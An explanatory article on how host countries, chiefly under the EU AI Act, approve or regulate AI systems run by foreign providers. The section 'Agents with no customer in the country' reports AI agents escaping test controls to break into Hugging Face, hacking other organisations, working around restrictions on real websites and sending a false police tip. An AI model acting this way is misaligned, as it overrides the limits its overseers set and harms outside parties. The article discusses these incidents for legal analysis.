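# Host-country approval of foreign-operated AI systems

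## Forms of permission and the ways a foreign AI system arrives

Host-country approval is the set of laws and official acts through which a country admits, restricts, refuses or removes artificial intelligence systems that foreign companies or governments build and run. Governments have long made such decisions about foreign aircraft and medicines. AI is harder to handle this way because a chatbot can gain a million users in a country without any object crossing the border or its maker employing anyone there.

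For most governments, deciding whether to permit an AI system almost always means deciding about foreign technology. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the United States and China control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), and that the fifty top-ranked foundation models all come from those two countries.

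Suppose a company in Country A builds a medical chatbot, and a hospital in Country B uses it to answer patients' questions and draft discharge letters. Country B, where people use the system, is the host country. Country A, whose law governs the company, is the home country, even if the company's servers are elsewhere. The company is the provider because it develops the system and offers it under its own name. The hospital is the deployer because it uses the system in its own work. The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses much the same terms. According to *Article 3*, the European Commission's page of the Act's definitions, a hospital that commissions a chatbot and puts it into service under the hospital's own name counts as a provider, and a patient who uses a chatbot at home for private reasons is not a deployer.

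Approval is used broadly here to mean any official act or legal condition required for the chatbot to be used lawfully. It need not involve a stamp or certificate.

### Four routes into a country

Most countries get frontier AI by remote access. A nurse at a hospital in Country B types a question into a web page or app, the model runs on the provider's computers, and the answer comes back. Country B can instruct or fine the hospital. It can also order network operators to block the provider's addresses and app stores to remove the app locally. If the provider has an office in Country B, the authorities can act against that too. Some customers buy through a bigger firm with more of a local presence. *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese news item from Eastmoney on Anthropic's stock-market filing, reports that the American company, which makes the Claude models,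 made about 47 per cent of its 2025 sales through partners such as Amazon and Google.

Country B can block a remote service, though imperfectly, but it cannot inspect the servers, check which version of the model answered the nurse, or keep the service running. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person its two most advanced models. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Customers who used them through the large cloud platforms lost access at the same time, Woodward and Rogoyski note, because the legal duty fell on the model's supplier. A host also cannot insist on being served. When Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model earlier that year, ORF Middle East, a think tank, pointed out that no foreign financial regulator could compel a private American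 company to supply it.

A provider, or a cloud company working with it, can instead run the chatbot in a data centre inside Country B, where inspectors can visit the building and see its machines, staff, power supply and stored patient records. This gives the host much more control over the data but less over the model, since the provider still holds the access keys, sends the updates and obeys the law of its home country. The American order of June 2026 covered re-exports and transfers within foreign countries as well as exports, so a model on local machines was not automatically exempt. Chatham House, the London policy institute, calls the gains in sovereignty from such investment partial, which seems right. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is more sceptical. Woodward and Rogoyski cite its findings that national data centres meant to escape American cloud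 platforms mostly shift a country's exposure to another layer of American technology.

Open weights change the situation much more. The weights are a model's trained numbers, and some developers publish them for anyone to download. The hospital, or a local firm working for it, can then run the chatbot on its own computers with no connection to the provider. Country B has authority over those computers and the people who operate them, and neither the provider nor Country A can turn them off. But the provider may have no contract, office or customers in Country B, and may not know that the hospital exists, so Country B may be unable to enforce any duties it places on the provider. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses that nobody can recall published weights and that users can remove an open model's safeguards more easily than a closed model's. A host country that regrets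 allowing an open model can forbid its use, but it has to find the copies to enforce the ban.

Open models are no longer a poor substitute for closed ones. According to the same report, the leading closed models are less than a year ahead on prominent benchmarks. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American evaluation which found that the model could occasionally complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, but was well behind the best closed models at writing working exploits. A hospital that uses a model to answer patients' questions hardly needs that extra capability. However, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and few hospitals own machines that could hold it, so the weights may still end up on a rented server. Woodward and Rogoyski also warn that governments may restrict the download channels,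 and advise countries to keep lawfully obtained copies and the computers to run them.

Finally, the AI may arrive inside a physical product such as a scanner, camera, car or drone. Existing law handles this route best, because customs officers can stop the object, a laboratory can test it, and an importer or dealer in the country answers for it. Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) describes Chinese companies, often with state financing, selling Latin American governments facial recognition and integrated command centres for policing. In these sales the host government is the customer and can write its conditions into the contract. But it cannot stop later software updates at the border. A camera that passed inspection in March may run different code in April, and if it sends its pictures abroad for analysis, it is a remote service as well as a product. Many systems combine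 routes in this way, so settling the status of the object does not settle the status of its later software or any remote service it uses.

### Forms of permission, from lightest to strictest

Under the lightest arrangement, which is common, the host country requires nothing specific to AI. A hospital can sign up for a foreign system immediately, subject to the privacy, medical and consumer law that already binds it. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) reviewed the laws, guidance and strategies of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, and found that about half had no binding provision of their own on general-purpose AI in force. Japan is one of them, but companies there face more pressure than the law suggests. An interviewee explained that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean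 "obey", and that much of the enforcement happens through public purchasing.

Under duties that apply on entry, no official reviews a chatbot beforehand, but a provider that offers a deficient system breaks the law. The EU's rules for high-risk systems mostly take this form. The provider must show through a conformity assessment that its system meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a paper on certifying AI, cites the legal scholar Ebers's objection that providers largely certify themselves without independent technical scrutiny.

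A host can also require a foreign provider to appoint a local representative, as the EU does. The law firm Bird & Bird lists this among the EU AI Act's obligations for foreign suppliers. The representative is a person or firm in the Union that accepts a written mandate to carry out the provider's obligations. This gives the authorities a local contact but no control over the servers.

Filing is the first of these forms of permission in which an official can hold up a launch. China requires providers of generative AI services for the public to submit them to the authorities and obtain a registration before launch. How strict a filing rule is depends on whether the office may refuse a filing and how long it may take to respond.

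A licence after examination goes further, because someone other than the provider tests the system and the host keeps it out until it is approved. Many countries already examine AI that counts as a medical device, which might include the hospital's chatbot if it gives diagnoses. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposal for a licensing scheme, therefore slightly overstates the difference when it contrasts AI with aircraft and medicines, which need certificates or approvals before use. Dubai's international financial centre offers a more general example. Its 2023 data protection rules forbid certain commercial uses of AI unless conditions are met, and a 2026 framework supplies the outside certification those conditions require. Most hosts could not run a licensing scheme for general-purpose models today. Schwab and colleagues count eleven jurisdictions with a body whose job includes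 evaluating AI, and only one of those bodies, the European AI Office, has powers to act on what it finds.

Like a licence, recognition of a foreign certificate requires the system to have been examined, but the host country accepts an examination that another country carried out. Countries do the same with each other's airworthiness certificates. The strictness of the examination depends entirely on the foreign examiner. Few authorities issue certificates for AI models yet, so there is little to recognise.

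Prohibition is the strictest form, and the EU AI Act bans a short list of practices. In the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, prohibitions address what somebody does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. Nearly 70 per cent of the absolute bans specify no way to detect a breach.

Countries do not necessarily adopt lighter controls before stricter ones. Peru has criminal prohibitions but none of the lighter controls. Each control also suits some routes of arrival better than others. A licence suits an object that customs can hold. A filing rule works for a company willing to wait before launching, but does nothing about a file that a local programmer has already downloaded.

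### The bargaining power of countries that only use AI

In the example, Country B has no frontier developer, so it governs models made by companies that, as Schwab and colleagues write, "it cannot license or tax". Part of the difficulty is technical. Training determines what a model can do, and every product built on the model inherits its abilities, including dangerous ones. A regulator who sees only the hospital's chatbot may see no sign of the dangerous ones. The rules therefore apply to whoever the regulator can reach, usually the deployer, the purchaser or the platform.

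Political pressure weakens the host country further. Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that a condition on market entry effectively regulates development whenever a company must change its model to meet it, and that an American developer that finds such a rule burdensome can enlist its own government against it. He thinks this kind of regulation worked while officials could negotiate it quietly, and that AI is now far too prominent for that. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that the Trump administration has already tied access to American AI technology to unrelated trade demands. The think tank Brookings cites the June 2026 shutdown as evidence of how exposed a dependent country is.

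Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer argue in *Global AI Governance* that states which only deploy AI can enforce their rules on deployers, such as hospitals, without foreign help, because the deployers are local. They expect many firms to compete at this level, with no giants, so companies that follow the rules will want their rivals to follow them too, and some will sue. To influence developers abroad, they recommend coalitions that write technical standards. Standards bodies usually give each country one vote, and under the AI Act a provider that follows the recognised standards is presumed to comply with the law. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer concede that regulating developers remains hard and that a hierarchy among states will persist.

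Their argument is strong for the hospital and weaker for the patient at home with a foreign app, where there is no deployer to fine. Consumer use of foreign apps is widespread. Malay Mail (2025) reported that nearly 80 per cent of consumer use of Claude in 2025 came from outside the United States. This gives Anthropic a reason to care about foreign rules, but a weaker one than the usage figure suggests. According to Eastmoney's item on the filing, only about a third of the company's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, and less than a fifth of all revenue came from subscriptions. Any single host country accounts for only part of that third. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes market power as leverage for a country that is an indispensable consumer of AI services, and few countries are.

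Whether strict rules spread from one market to others depends largely on what a provider must change to comply. Schwab and colleagues set out two opposed arguments. In the first, a provider can offer the same trained model everywhere and vary only the paperwork, giving Europe full documentation and everyone else the minimum, so strict rules do not spread. In the second, the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, and making a separate model for each market costs enough that the European version becomes the global one. The second argument is more plausible for frontier models, whose safety measures apply to the model itself, than for an ordinary hospital chatbot.

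A valuable market gives a host influence over the company but much less over the company's government. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that growing foreign revenue makes withdrawal commercially unattractive, but that the June 2026 order overrode commercial preference. Hosts would have more influence if many acted together. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht allows that regulation across large parts of the world could cut AI revenue enough to discourage investment, though he presents it as an option for countries already losing out. Chatham House advises countries that align with one of the two powers to trade on market access, write guarantees of access into bilateral agreements, and keep enough technical skill at home to evaluate foreign systems. A fallback matters just as much, because a threat to refuse a foreign chatbot carries more weight if, for example, the hospital using it could switch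 to an open model within a month.

### The order of decisions

When a hospital in Country B wants to use the chatbot, an official there must answer several questions, and each answer narrows the later ones. The official first decides whether the system operates in Country B if every server is abroad and, if it does, which form of permission the law requires. If the law requires proof of safety, the official must decide whether the provider's own tests or a foreign authority's certificate is enough, or whether Country B must examine the model itself. The official then decides whether the model and the patients' records must stay on machines in the country, and whether the provider's owners, or the government behind them, are a reason to refuse permission regardless of the test results. The official must also decide what the hospital will do if Country A cuts off the service, how Country B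 can suspend a system itself, and on what terms it will let the system back in.

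## Deciding whether a foreign system operates in the country

The official in Country B can ask for a filing or a certificate for a chatbot that runs abroad only if the law defines a link between the system and the country. Legislators have chosen different links. EU law applies if the provider offers the system in the Union or, failing that, if somebody there uses its output. China's rules for generative AI apply if a service reaches the public inside China, and a California statute classifies developers by size.

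### Offering a system on the market

Article 2(1)(a) of the AI Act covers providers that place an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 2*, which includes the 2026 amendments). Placing on the market means making the system or model available there for the first time in the course of business, whether for payment or free. The location of the servers is irrelevant. The law firm Freshfields lists the European Commission's examples of ways to place a model on the market, which include an API (a connection that lets other software call the model), a chatbot on a web page, an app in an app store, a public download hub and a copy on the customer's own machines.

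A provider does not necessarily offer a service to Europeans just because they can reach it. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* advises reading the Commission's examples in line with the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product law. Under the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, an online offer counts if the seller targets customers in the Union, as shown by evidence such as the website's languages, currencies and delivery areas. A provider that sells subscriptions in euros to Portuguese hospitals clearly meets this test. A provider that refuses European sign-ups probably does not, even if it later finds that a nurse in Lisbon got in through a foreign network address.

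The second limb of Article 2(1)(a) covers providers that "put into service" an AI system in the Union, either by supplying it directly to a deployer for first use or by using it there themselves. This limb mentions only systems, not models. A model is the trained core, and a system is the working product built around it, with an interface, tools and permissions. The distinction matters little for the hospital's chatbot, which combines the two, but much of the argument about models that a company keeps to itself depends on it.

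### Using the output in the territory

Under Article 2(1)(c), the Act also applies to providers and deployers outside the Union if their system's output is used inside it. Recital 22, in the Act's preamble, gives the reason. According to a commentary on Mondaq, the concern was that a European firm would contract work out to an operator abroad, who would run a high-risk system that never entered the Union and send back the results.

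Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing for AI companies, points out that a single AI-generated item, made in India and shared on social media in Europe, could bring the AI system's original provider under the Act. The Commission's guidelines on transparency soften this by stating that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised later use should not be enough by itself. Slaughter and May objects that it is unclear what a provider must do to qualify for this exception, since other Commission guidance suggests that a ban in the terms of use may not suffice.

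Recital 22 refers to output *intended* for use in the Union, while the article requires only that the output be used there. Reading an intent requirement into the article would make the test workable, and the Commission's guidance tends to support that reading. But only the article is binding, so a foreign provider who relies on the recital is taking a risk.

### Serving the public, and counting size

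Article 2 of China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, is narrower. It covers anyone who uses the technology to provide content-generating services to the public within mainland China, but not companies and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to that public. A later article allows for blocking services that come from abroad. The Measures would cover the hospital's chatbot when it answers patients, but arguably not when it drafts discharge letters for staff. They do not define "the public", so a foreign firm that sells only to businesses cannot be sure it is exempt.

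Size thresholds, by contrast, don't depend on where a system operates. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act puts extra duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual gross revenue and is not expressly limited to companies based in California. A French or Chinese developer could therefore meet the definition, but the state would still have to show that it has jurisdiction over the company under ordinary principles.

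An official can check a revenue figure without arguing about where a conversation took place, but size is a poor measure of what a system can do. The EU uses computing power, rather than revenue, to presume which general-purpose models carry systemic risk. Slaughter and May notes that a "student" model can absorb many of a larger model's abilities through distillation (training on the larger model's outputs), while the EU's guidelines ignore the computing power that went into the larger model. A small foreign firm with a capable distilled model could stay below the threshold.

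### What falls outside the rules

Even when a link exists, Article 2 excludes several kinds of system from the Act. The military exclusion covers systems sold or used *exclusively* for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the operator is an army or a private contractor. It covers foreign image-recognition software that an army buys for targeting, but not a city police force's use of the same software to look for suspects.

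The exemption for foreign public authorities is narrow. It covers authorities of non-EU countries and international organisations only when they use AI under agreements for law enforcement and judicial cooperation with the EU or a member state, and provide adequate safeguards for fundamental rights. An American police agency matching faces for a joint investigation might qualify, but a foreign state offering a chatbot to European citizens would not.

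The Act has two research exclusions, which people tend to confuse. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity before a system or model goes on the market or into service, but it does not exclude testing in real-world conditions. The exemption for private users does not extend to the provider. The Act does not cover free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk or fall under its prohibitions or transparency rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment that Brussels presented as a simplification, changed how Article 2 treats products with their own safety laws but did not change the territorial tests.

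### Models that stay inside the company

AI companies often use their best models internally before selling them, and may never sell some. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Lawfare, September 2026), Andrš argues that the AI Act may still cover models a company never releases, and that developers cannot rely on secrecy to avoid it.

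On a first reading, the EU AI Act does not seem to cover unreleased models. Article 2(1)(a) applies to general-purpose models only once a provider places them on the market, and the definition in Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on unreleased models, concludes from these provisions that the summer's incidents fall into a structural gap in the Act.

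The difference between a model and a system offers a way around the gap. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the safety organisation Apollo Research, observes that a company gets little use from a bare model. Its engineers build the model into, for example, a coding agent with access to files and servers. That agent is an AI system, and using it in the Union for its intended purpose counts as putting it into service. Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.

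Recital 97 also makes an exception for a model that a company uses only in internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as on the market if the internal process is essential to such a product or service, or affects the rights of people in the Union. A model that writes most of the code for a chatbot sold in Europe is arguably essential in this sense, although a company would dispute that.

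The research exclusions narrow the argument further but don't defeat it. Pistillo stresses the words "specifically" and "sole" in Article 2(6), and notes that Recital 25 separates scientific from product-oriented research. He borrows a boundary from the EU's chemicals law, where scientific research means laboratory work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne a year, and scaling up production is product research. By this analogy, a small model trained to study deception is exempt, but a model that helps to build the next commercial model is not. The analogy is sensible but hardly compelling, because "scientific research" in EU data protection law, which Pistillo also mentions, is broad enough to include technological development and privately funded work.

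Geography is the harder problem for Andrš. If the developer's Dublin staff use the agent every day, the use is in the Union. If only engineers in San Francisco use it, the law could apply to the company only through the agent's output, for example if the company sends the agent's research results to Dublin and people there work from them. Her claim therefore seems right for in-house systems with European users, and plausible for models that sustain a service on the European market. It is weak for a model still being tested in another country. It also relies heavily on a recital, which a court may use to interpret an article but not to override one.

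Some American states have avoided this question by naming internal use in the statute. Pistillo notes that California's act requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from the internal use of their frontier models, and Huxiu reports that Illinois lists development itself among the activities that trigger its law.

### Agents with no customer in the country

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* reports that several models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet while OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on them in July 2026. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents executed code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. A research model that OpenAI had never released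 did most of this. Hugging Face had not ordered a service from these agents, so no offer or customer connected them with any market.

The Commission, which has since sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about such incidents, thinks the Act can apply. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports an official's view that the Union will not enforce the Act during testing but can do so once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, answered that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service.

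Scannell's reading fits the wording better, at least for the unreleased model. Article 2 depends on what a provider offers or a person uses, and an impact on the market is neither. The exception for real-world testing doesn't change this, since the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, to gather data and check conformity. Under the output test, it is odd to say that Hugging Face "used" an intruder's commands.

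However, a second model took part, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) identifies as GPT-5.6 Sol. The Article 2(8) exclusion covers only activity before a model's release, so it no longer applied to GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI had already placed that model on the EU market. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. It would be much harder to decide whether the Act covers an incident involving only unreleased models.

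Anthropic's incidents raise the same difficulty. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's models had hacked into three other organisations during testing. In October the company disclosed, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, The Business Times reported, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders. Some of the actions happened in internal use rather than in evaluations, which matters legally because an agent that employees use for ordinary work is in service, so its provider can't call the work pre-market testing. The Union's rules would still apply only if the provider used the agent in the Union or somebody there used its output.

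General law applied instead, and it applies whether or not a system is on the market. So far, the legal action has been in the United States. A legal nonprofit sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law, and OpenAI calls the suit meritless. California itself sued in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. In Europe, Article 2(8) requires testing to comply with other EU law, including data protection law. The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to take jurisdiction over an attack on a computer in their territory, wherever the attacker is.

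The damaged machine gives a host country a much firmer link than any market rule does. Prosecution is difficult, though, because the directive covers intentional access, and OpenAI's staff did not tell the agents to attack Hugging Face. Huxiu remarks that a human who did the same would have committed a series of crimes. When agents do it, a negligence claim against the company looks more promising than a prosecution, but neither gives officials any say before an agent operates in the country.

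Agents doing lawful tasks are also hard to classify. Suppose a tourist in Country A sends an agent to book a room on a Lisbon hotel's website, and the agent's provider has no European customers. The hotel acts on the booking, so on a literal reading of the Act it uses the agent's output in the Union, and that use is foreseeable. The Act would impose few duties for a hotel booking, but it would be strange if every such visit brought a foreign provider under it. The European Commission describes its regulatory thinking on agents as preliminary.

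### Five cases

An employer in Lisbon might send job applications to a firm abroad, which ranks them with its own software and returns a shortlist. The market test may not cover this arrangement, because the firm sold a service and kept the system. The output test is meant for such cases. If the employer instead logs in and runs the software itself, the firm has placed the system on the market and the employer is a deployer.

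In the other case, a hospital downloads an open model. By the Commission's list, the developer placed the model on the Union market when it uploaded the weights to a public hub, and a local firm that turns the weights into a chatbot under its own name becomes the provider of that system. The law therefore clearly covers the model, but its developer may have few obligations. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, Article 54 requires a foreign developer of an open model to have a representative in the Union only if the model presents systemic risk.

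| Case | Offered on the market (EU) | Output used in the territory (EU) | Service to the public (China) | Size threshold (California) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chatbot app with local subscribers | Yes | Yes, but not needed | Yes | Extra duties only for a frontier developer above $500 million in revenue |
| CV screening abroad for a local employer | Doubtful if the firm returns only a shortlist | Yes | No, if it serves only employers | No, unless the firm also develops frontier models |
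| Downloaded weights | Yes, through the public hub | Not needed; the local user is a deployer | Only once somebody builds a public service on them | Depends on the developer, not on the downloads |
| In-house model | Disputed; stronger if staff in the EU use it in a system | Possible if staff in the EU use its results | No | Yes for a large developer, including internal use |
| Agent visiting a local site, no local customer | No on the wording; the Commission disagrees if it escapes from testing and affects the market | Arguable for a booking, weak for a break-in | No | Depends on the developer, not on the site |

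## Entering the EU market as a non-EU provider

A foreign provider covered by the AI Act must meet certain duties, some of them before launch, but does not need a general licence. An outside body must examine the system before launch in only a few cases, such as software that counts as a medical device. General-purpose models do not need outside approval before release.

The hospital's chatbot is subject to two sets of duties, one for the finished system and one for the model inside it. The duties on models already apply. The July 2026 amendment delayed the duties on high-risk systems by sixteen months for listed areas of use and by a year for regulated products. Guides that say these duties start in August 2026 are out of date. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amendment in full.

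| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over those models; chatbots must tell people that they are talking to a machine |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marks on the output of generative systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties on general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
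| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for systems in listed areas such as hiring and emergency triage |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems meant for public authorities |

### Classifying the system

Under Article 6 of the AI Act, a system is high-risk if it is a product that already needs an outside assessment under an EU safety law listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. It is also high-risk if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, marking exams, credit scoring or emergency triage. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the article in its current form.

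A system's category depends mostly on what the provider says it is for. Suppose a provider sells a chatbot to a hospital in Lisbon. If the provider advertises it as able to suggest diagnoses, it is probably a medical device that needs an outside assessment, and the high-risk duties start in August 2028. If the provider offers it for deciding which emergency patients a doctor should see first, it comes under Annex III. If it only answers questions about visiting hours and tidies the wording of discharge letters, it is probably not high-risk, and the provider's main duty to patients is to make clear that they are talking to a machine.

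A provider may also conclude that a system in an Annex III area is not high-risk because, for example, it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for a human decision. Systems that profile people cannot use this exemption. The provider decides this alone, records its reasons, and enters the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed dropping the database entry. EDRi's *Safeguard the AI Act* (2026), an open letter from digital rights campaigners, welcomed Parliament and Council's decision to keep it, but objected that both wanted to leave out the reason for the exemption and the list of countries where the provider sells the system. The final amendment deleted both. An official in Lisbon can see in the database that a foreign provider has claimed the exemption, but has to ask the provider why, and whether anybody in Portugal uses the system.

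A provider can also use its terms of sale to stay out of the high-risk category. If the Lisbon hospital turns a general chatbot into a triage tool, the hospital becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Under the amended Article 25, the original provider must then supply technical documentation, explain known failures and give access for testing, unless it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. A contract clause could therefore leave the hospital with a provider's duties but no right under Article 25 to the information it needs to meet them.

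### Assessment, mostly by the provider itself

A high-risk system needs a risk-management process, suitable training data, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for the deployer, human oversight, and adequate accuracy and security. The provider also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the product. The conformity assessment checks that all of this is in place.

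For nearly every Annex III system, the provider checks its own compliance with the Act. It confirms that its quality management system meets the Act's rules, uses the technical documentation to check the system against each requirement, and verifies that its design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and can start selling. No authority has to read the file before launch, but the provider keeps it for ten years and shows it to an authority on request.

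Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, are the only systems in Annex III that may need outside assessment. Their provider may assess them itself only if it has applied recognised technical standards or specifications. Otherwise, a notified body, a testing organisation designated by an EU member state, must assess them. For regulated products such as medical devices, the amended Article 43(3) adds the AI requirements to the assessment already required by product law, so the notified body that examines a diagnostic chatbot as a medical device also checks it against them.

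The amendment also created something close to a licence in one narrow case. When a company has built both the model and a high-risk system that needs an outside assessment, the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces much of the Act, is responsible for testing the system before it goes on sale, but must have notified bodies do the work. The rule excludes regulated products, so it mostly concerns biometric systems.

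A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, so a foreign firm has a reason to launch an Annex III system in November 2027 rather than January 2028. It is hard to say how much this exemption helps a chatbot provider, which may replace its model every few months. For systems meant for public authorities, the exemption ends in August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

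### The representative, the importer and the register

Before a non-EU provider makes a high-risk system available in the Union, it must appoint an authorised representative there. The European Commission's *Article 22* page sets out what the written mandate must cover. The representative checks that the declaration of conformity and technical documentation exist and that the provider carried out the right assessment. It keeps the documents for ten years and gives them, along with any logs the provider controls, to an authority that makes a reasoned request. Authorities may deal with the representative in addition to the provider or instead of it.

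If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate and immediately tell the authority why. The authority gets a warning from somebody who has seen the file, but loses its local contact when it needs one. Article 22 does not specify who keeps the ten-year record afterwards.

The provider chooses and presumably pays its representative, so there is reason to doubt how closely the representative will scrutinize the provider. Friedl, writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, points out that authorities can also fine representatives, which gives them a reason to take care. He also notes that failing to appoint a representative is a formal breach. If the provider does not correct the breach, the authorities must restrict or prohibit the system.

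Article 23 also requires checks by the importer, the firm in the Union that puts a foreign company's system on the market. A Portuguese importer of foreign scanners, for example, must make sure that the manufacturer has completed the conformity assessment, drawn up the documentation, applied the CE mark and appointed a representative. An importer with good reason to think that a scanner breaks the rules must not sell it. If a hospital buys a subscription to a system on the provider's own website, there is usually no importer, and nobody in Portugal makes these checks before staff use the system.

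The provider or its representative must also register most Annex III systems in the EU database before launch. Registration does not require approval.

### Assessment bodies outside the Union

A foreign provider that needs an outside assessment might prefer to get it in its own country. The European Commission's *Article 39* allows bodies in a non-EU country to do the work of notified bodies if the EU has an agreement with that country and the bodies meet the AI Act's requirements or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. Recital 127, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39 Conformity Assessment Bodies of Third Countries*, connects this to the EU's commitments under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade.

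Under Article 39, the foreign body would test against the AI Act, not its own country's rules. A Japanese manufacturer could therefore avoid hiring a European tester, but a Japanese safety certificate would still not be valid in the EU. Article 39 also does not help firms that sell hiring software, which assess their own systems anyway, or developers of general-purpose models, because the Act has no certificate for models.

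### Duties on the model

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that every provider of a general-purpose model must document the model for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the model's training content. The documentation for the authorities includes how the provider trained and tested the model, and the provider submits it only if the AI Office asks for it. The summary follows the AI Office's template.

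The copyright duty extends furthest outside the EU. A provider's copyright policy must respect copyright holders' right under EU law to reserve their works from text and data mining. According to Recital 106, this applies wherever the training took place, so that a provider cannot gain an advantage by training in a country with looser rules. A company that trained its model entirely in Country A, and lawfully under that country's rules, still needs a policy that meets the EU standard. This broad reading rests on a recital, though, so a court might interpret the duty more narrowly.

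Non-EU providers of general-purpose AI models also need a representative. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* gives the text of Article 54, which closely follows Article 22. The representative verifies that the documentation exists and that the provider has met its obligations, keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model's release, and answers to the AI Office. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and give the office its reasons. Verifying that a provider has met all its obligations is a lot to ask of an outside firm, because for the most capable models those obligations include safety testing.

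Providers of open models have fewer duties. A provider needs no representative and no technical documentation if it licenses the model for anyone to use, modify and distribute, and publishes the weights and information on the architecture and usage. It still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk.

Foreign developers sometimes try to keep a model out of the EU. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), if a developer has clearly excluded the EU market and a local firm builds the model into a product there anyway, the local firm takes on the duties of the model's provider. As a rule of thumb, a Lisbon firm that fine-tunes a foreign model for hospital use becomes the provider of a new model only if the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the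 computing power used to train the original.

### Systemic risk

The heaviest duties apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. According to Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a law blog, the Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, counting each addition or multiplication of two numbers as one. If 10,000 chips each performed 10^15 operations a second without pause, they would together perform 10^19 a second and reach the threshold in about eleven and a half days. Real chips run well below their top speed, so it would take weeks in practice.

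The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the computing-power threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. A company plans its computing budget before training starts, so the duty can arise long before release. This is the closest the Act comes to a filing rule for models, but notifying the Commission does not delay the launch. The provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computing power used to train it, and the Commission can reject that argument. According to the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*, the Commission may also designate a model as posing systemic risk if it learns about the model without a notification.

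Under Article 55, the provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines it runs on against attack. The evaluation must include trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. The Act leaves most of the detail to a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing it is voluntary. A provider may rely on the code to show that it complies with the Act, but signing does not create the presumption of compliance that comes with harmonised standards.

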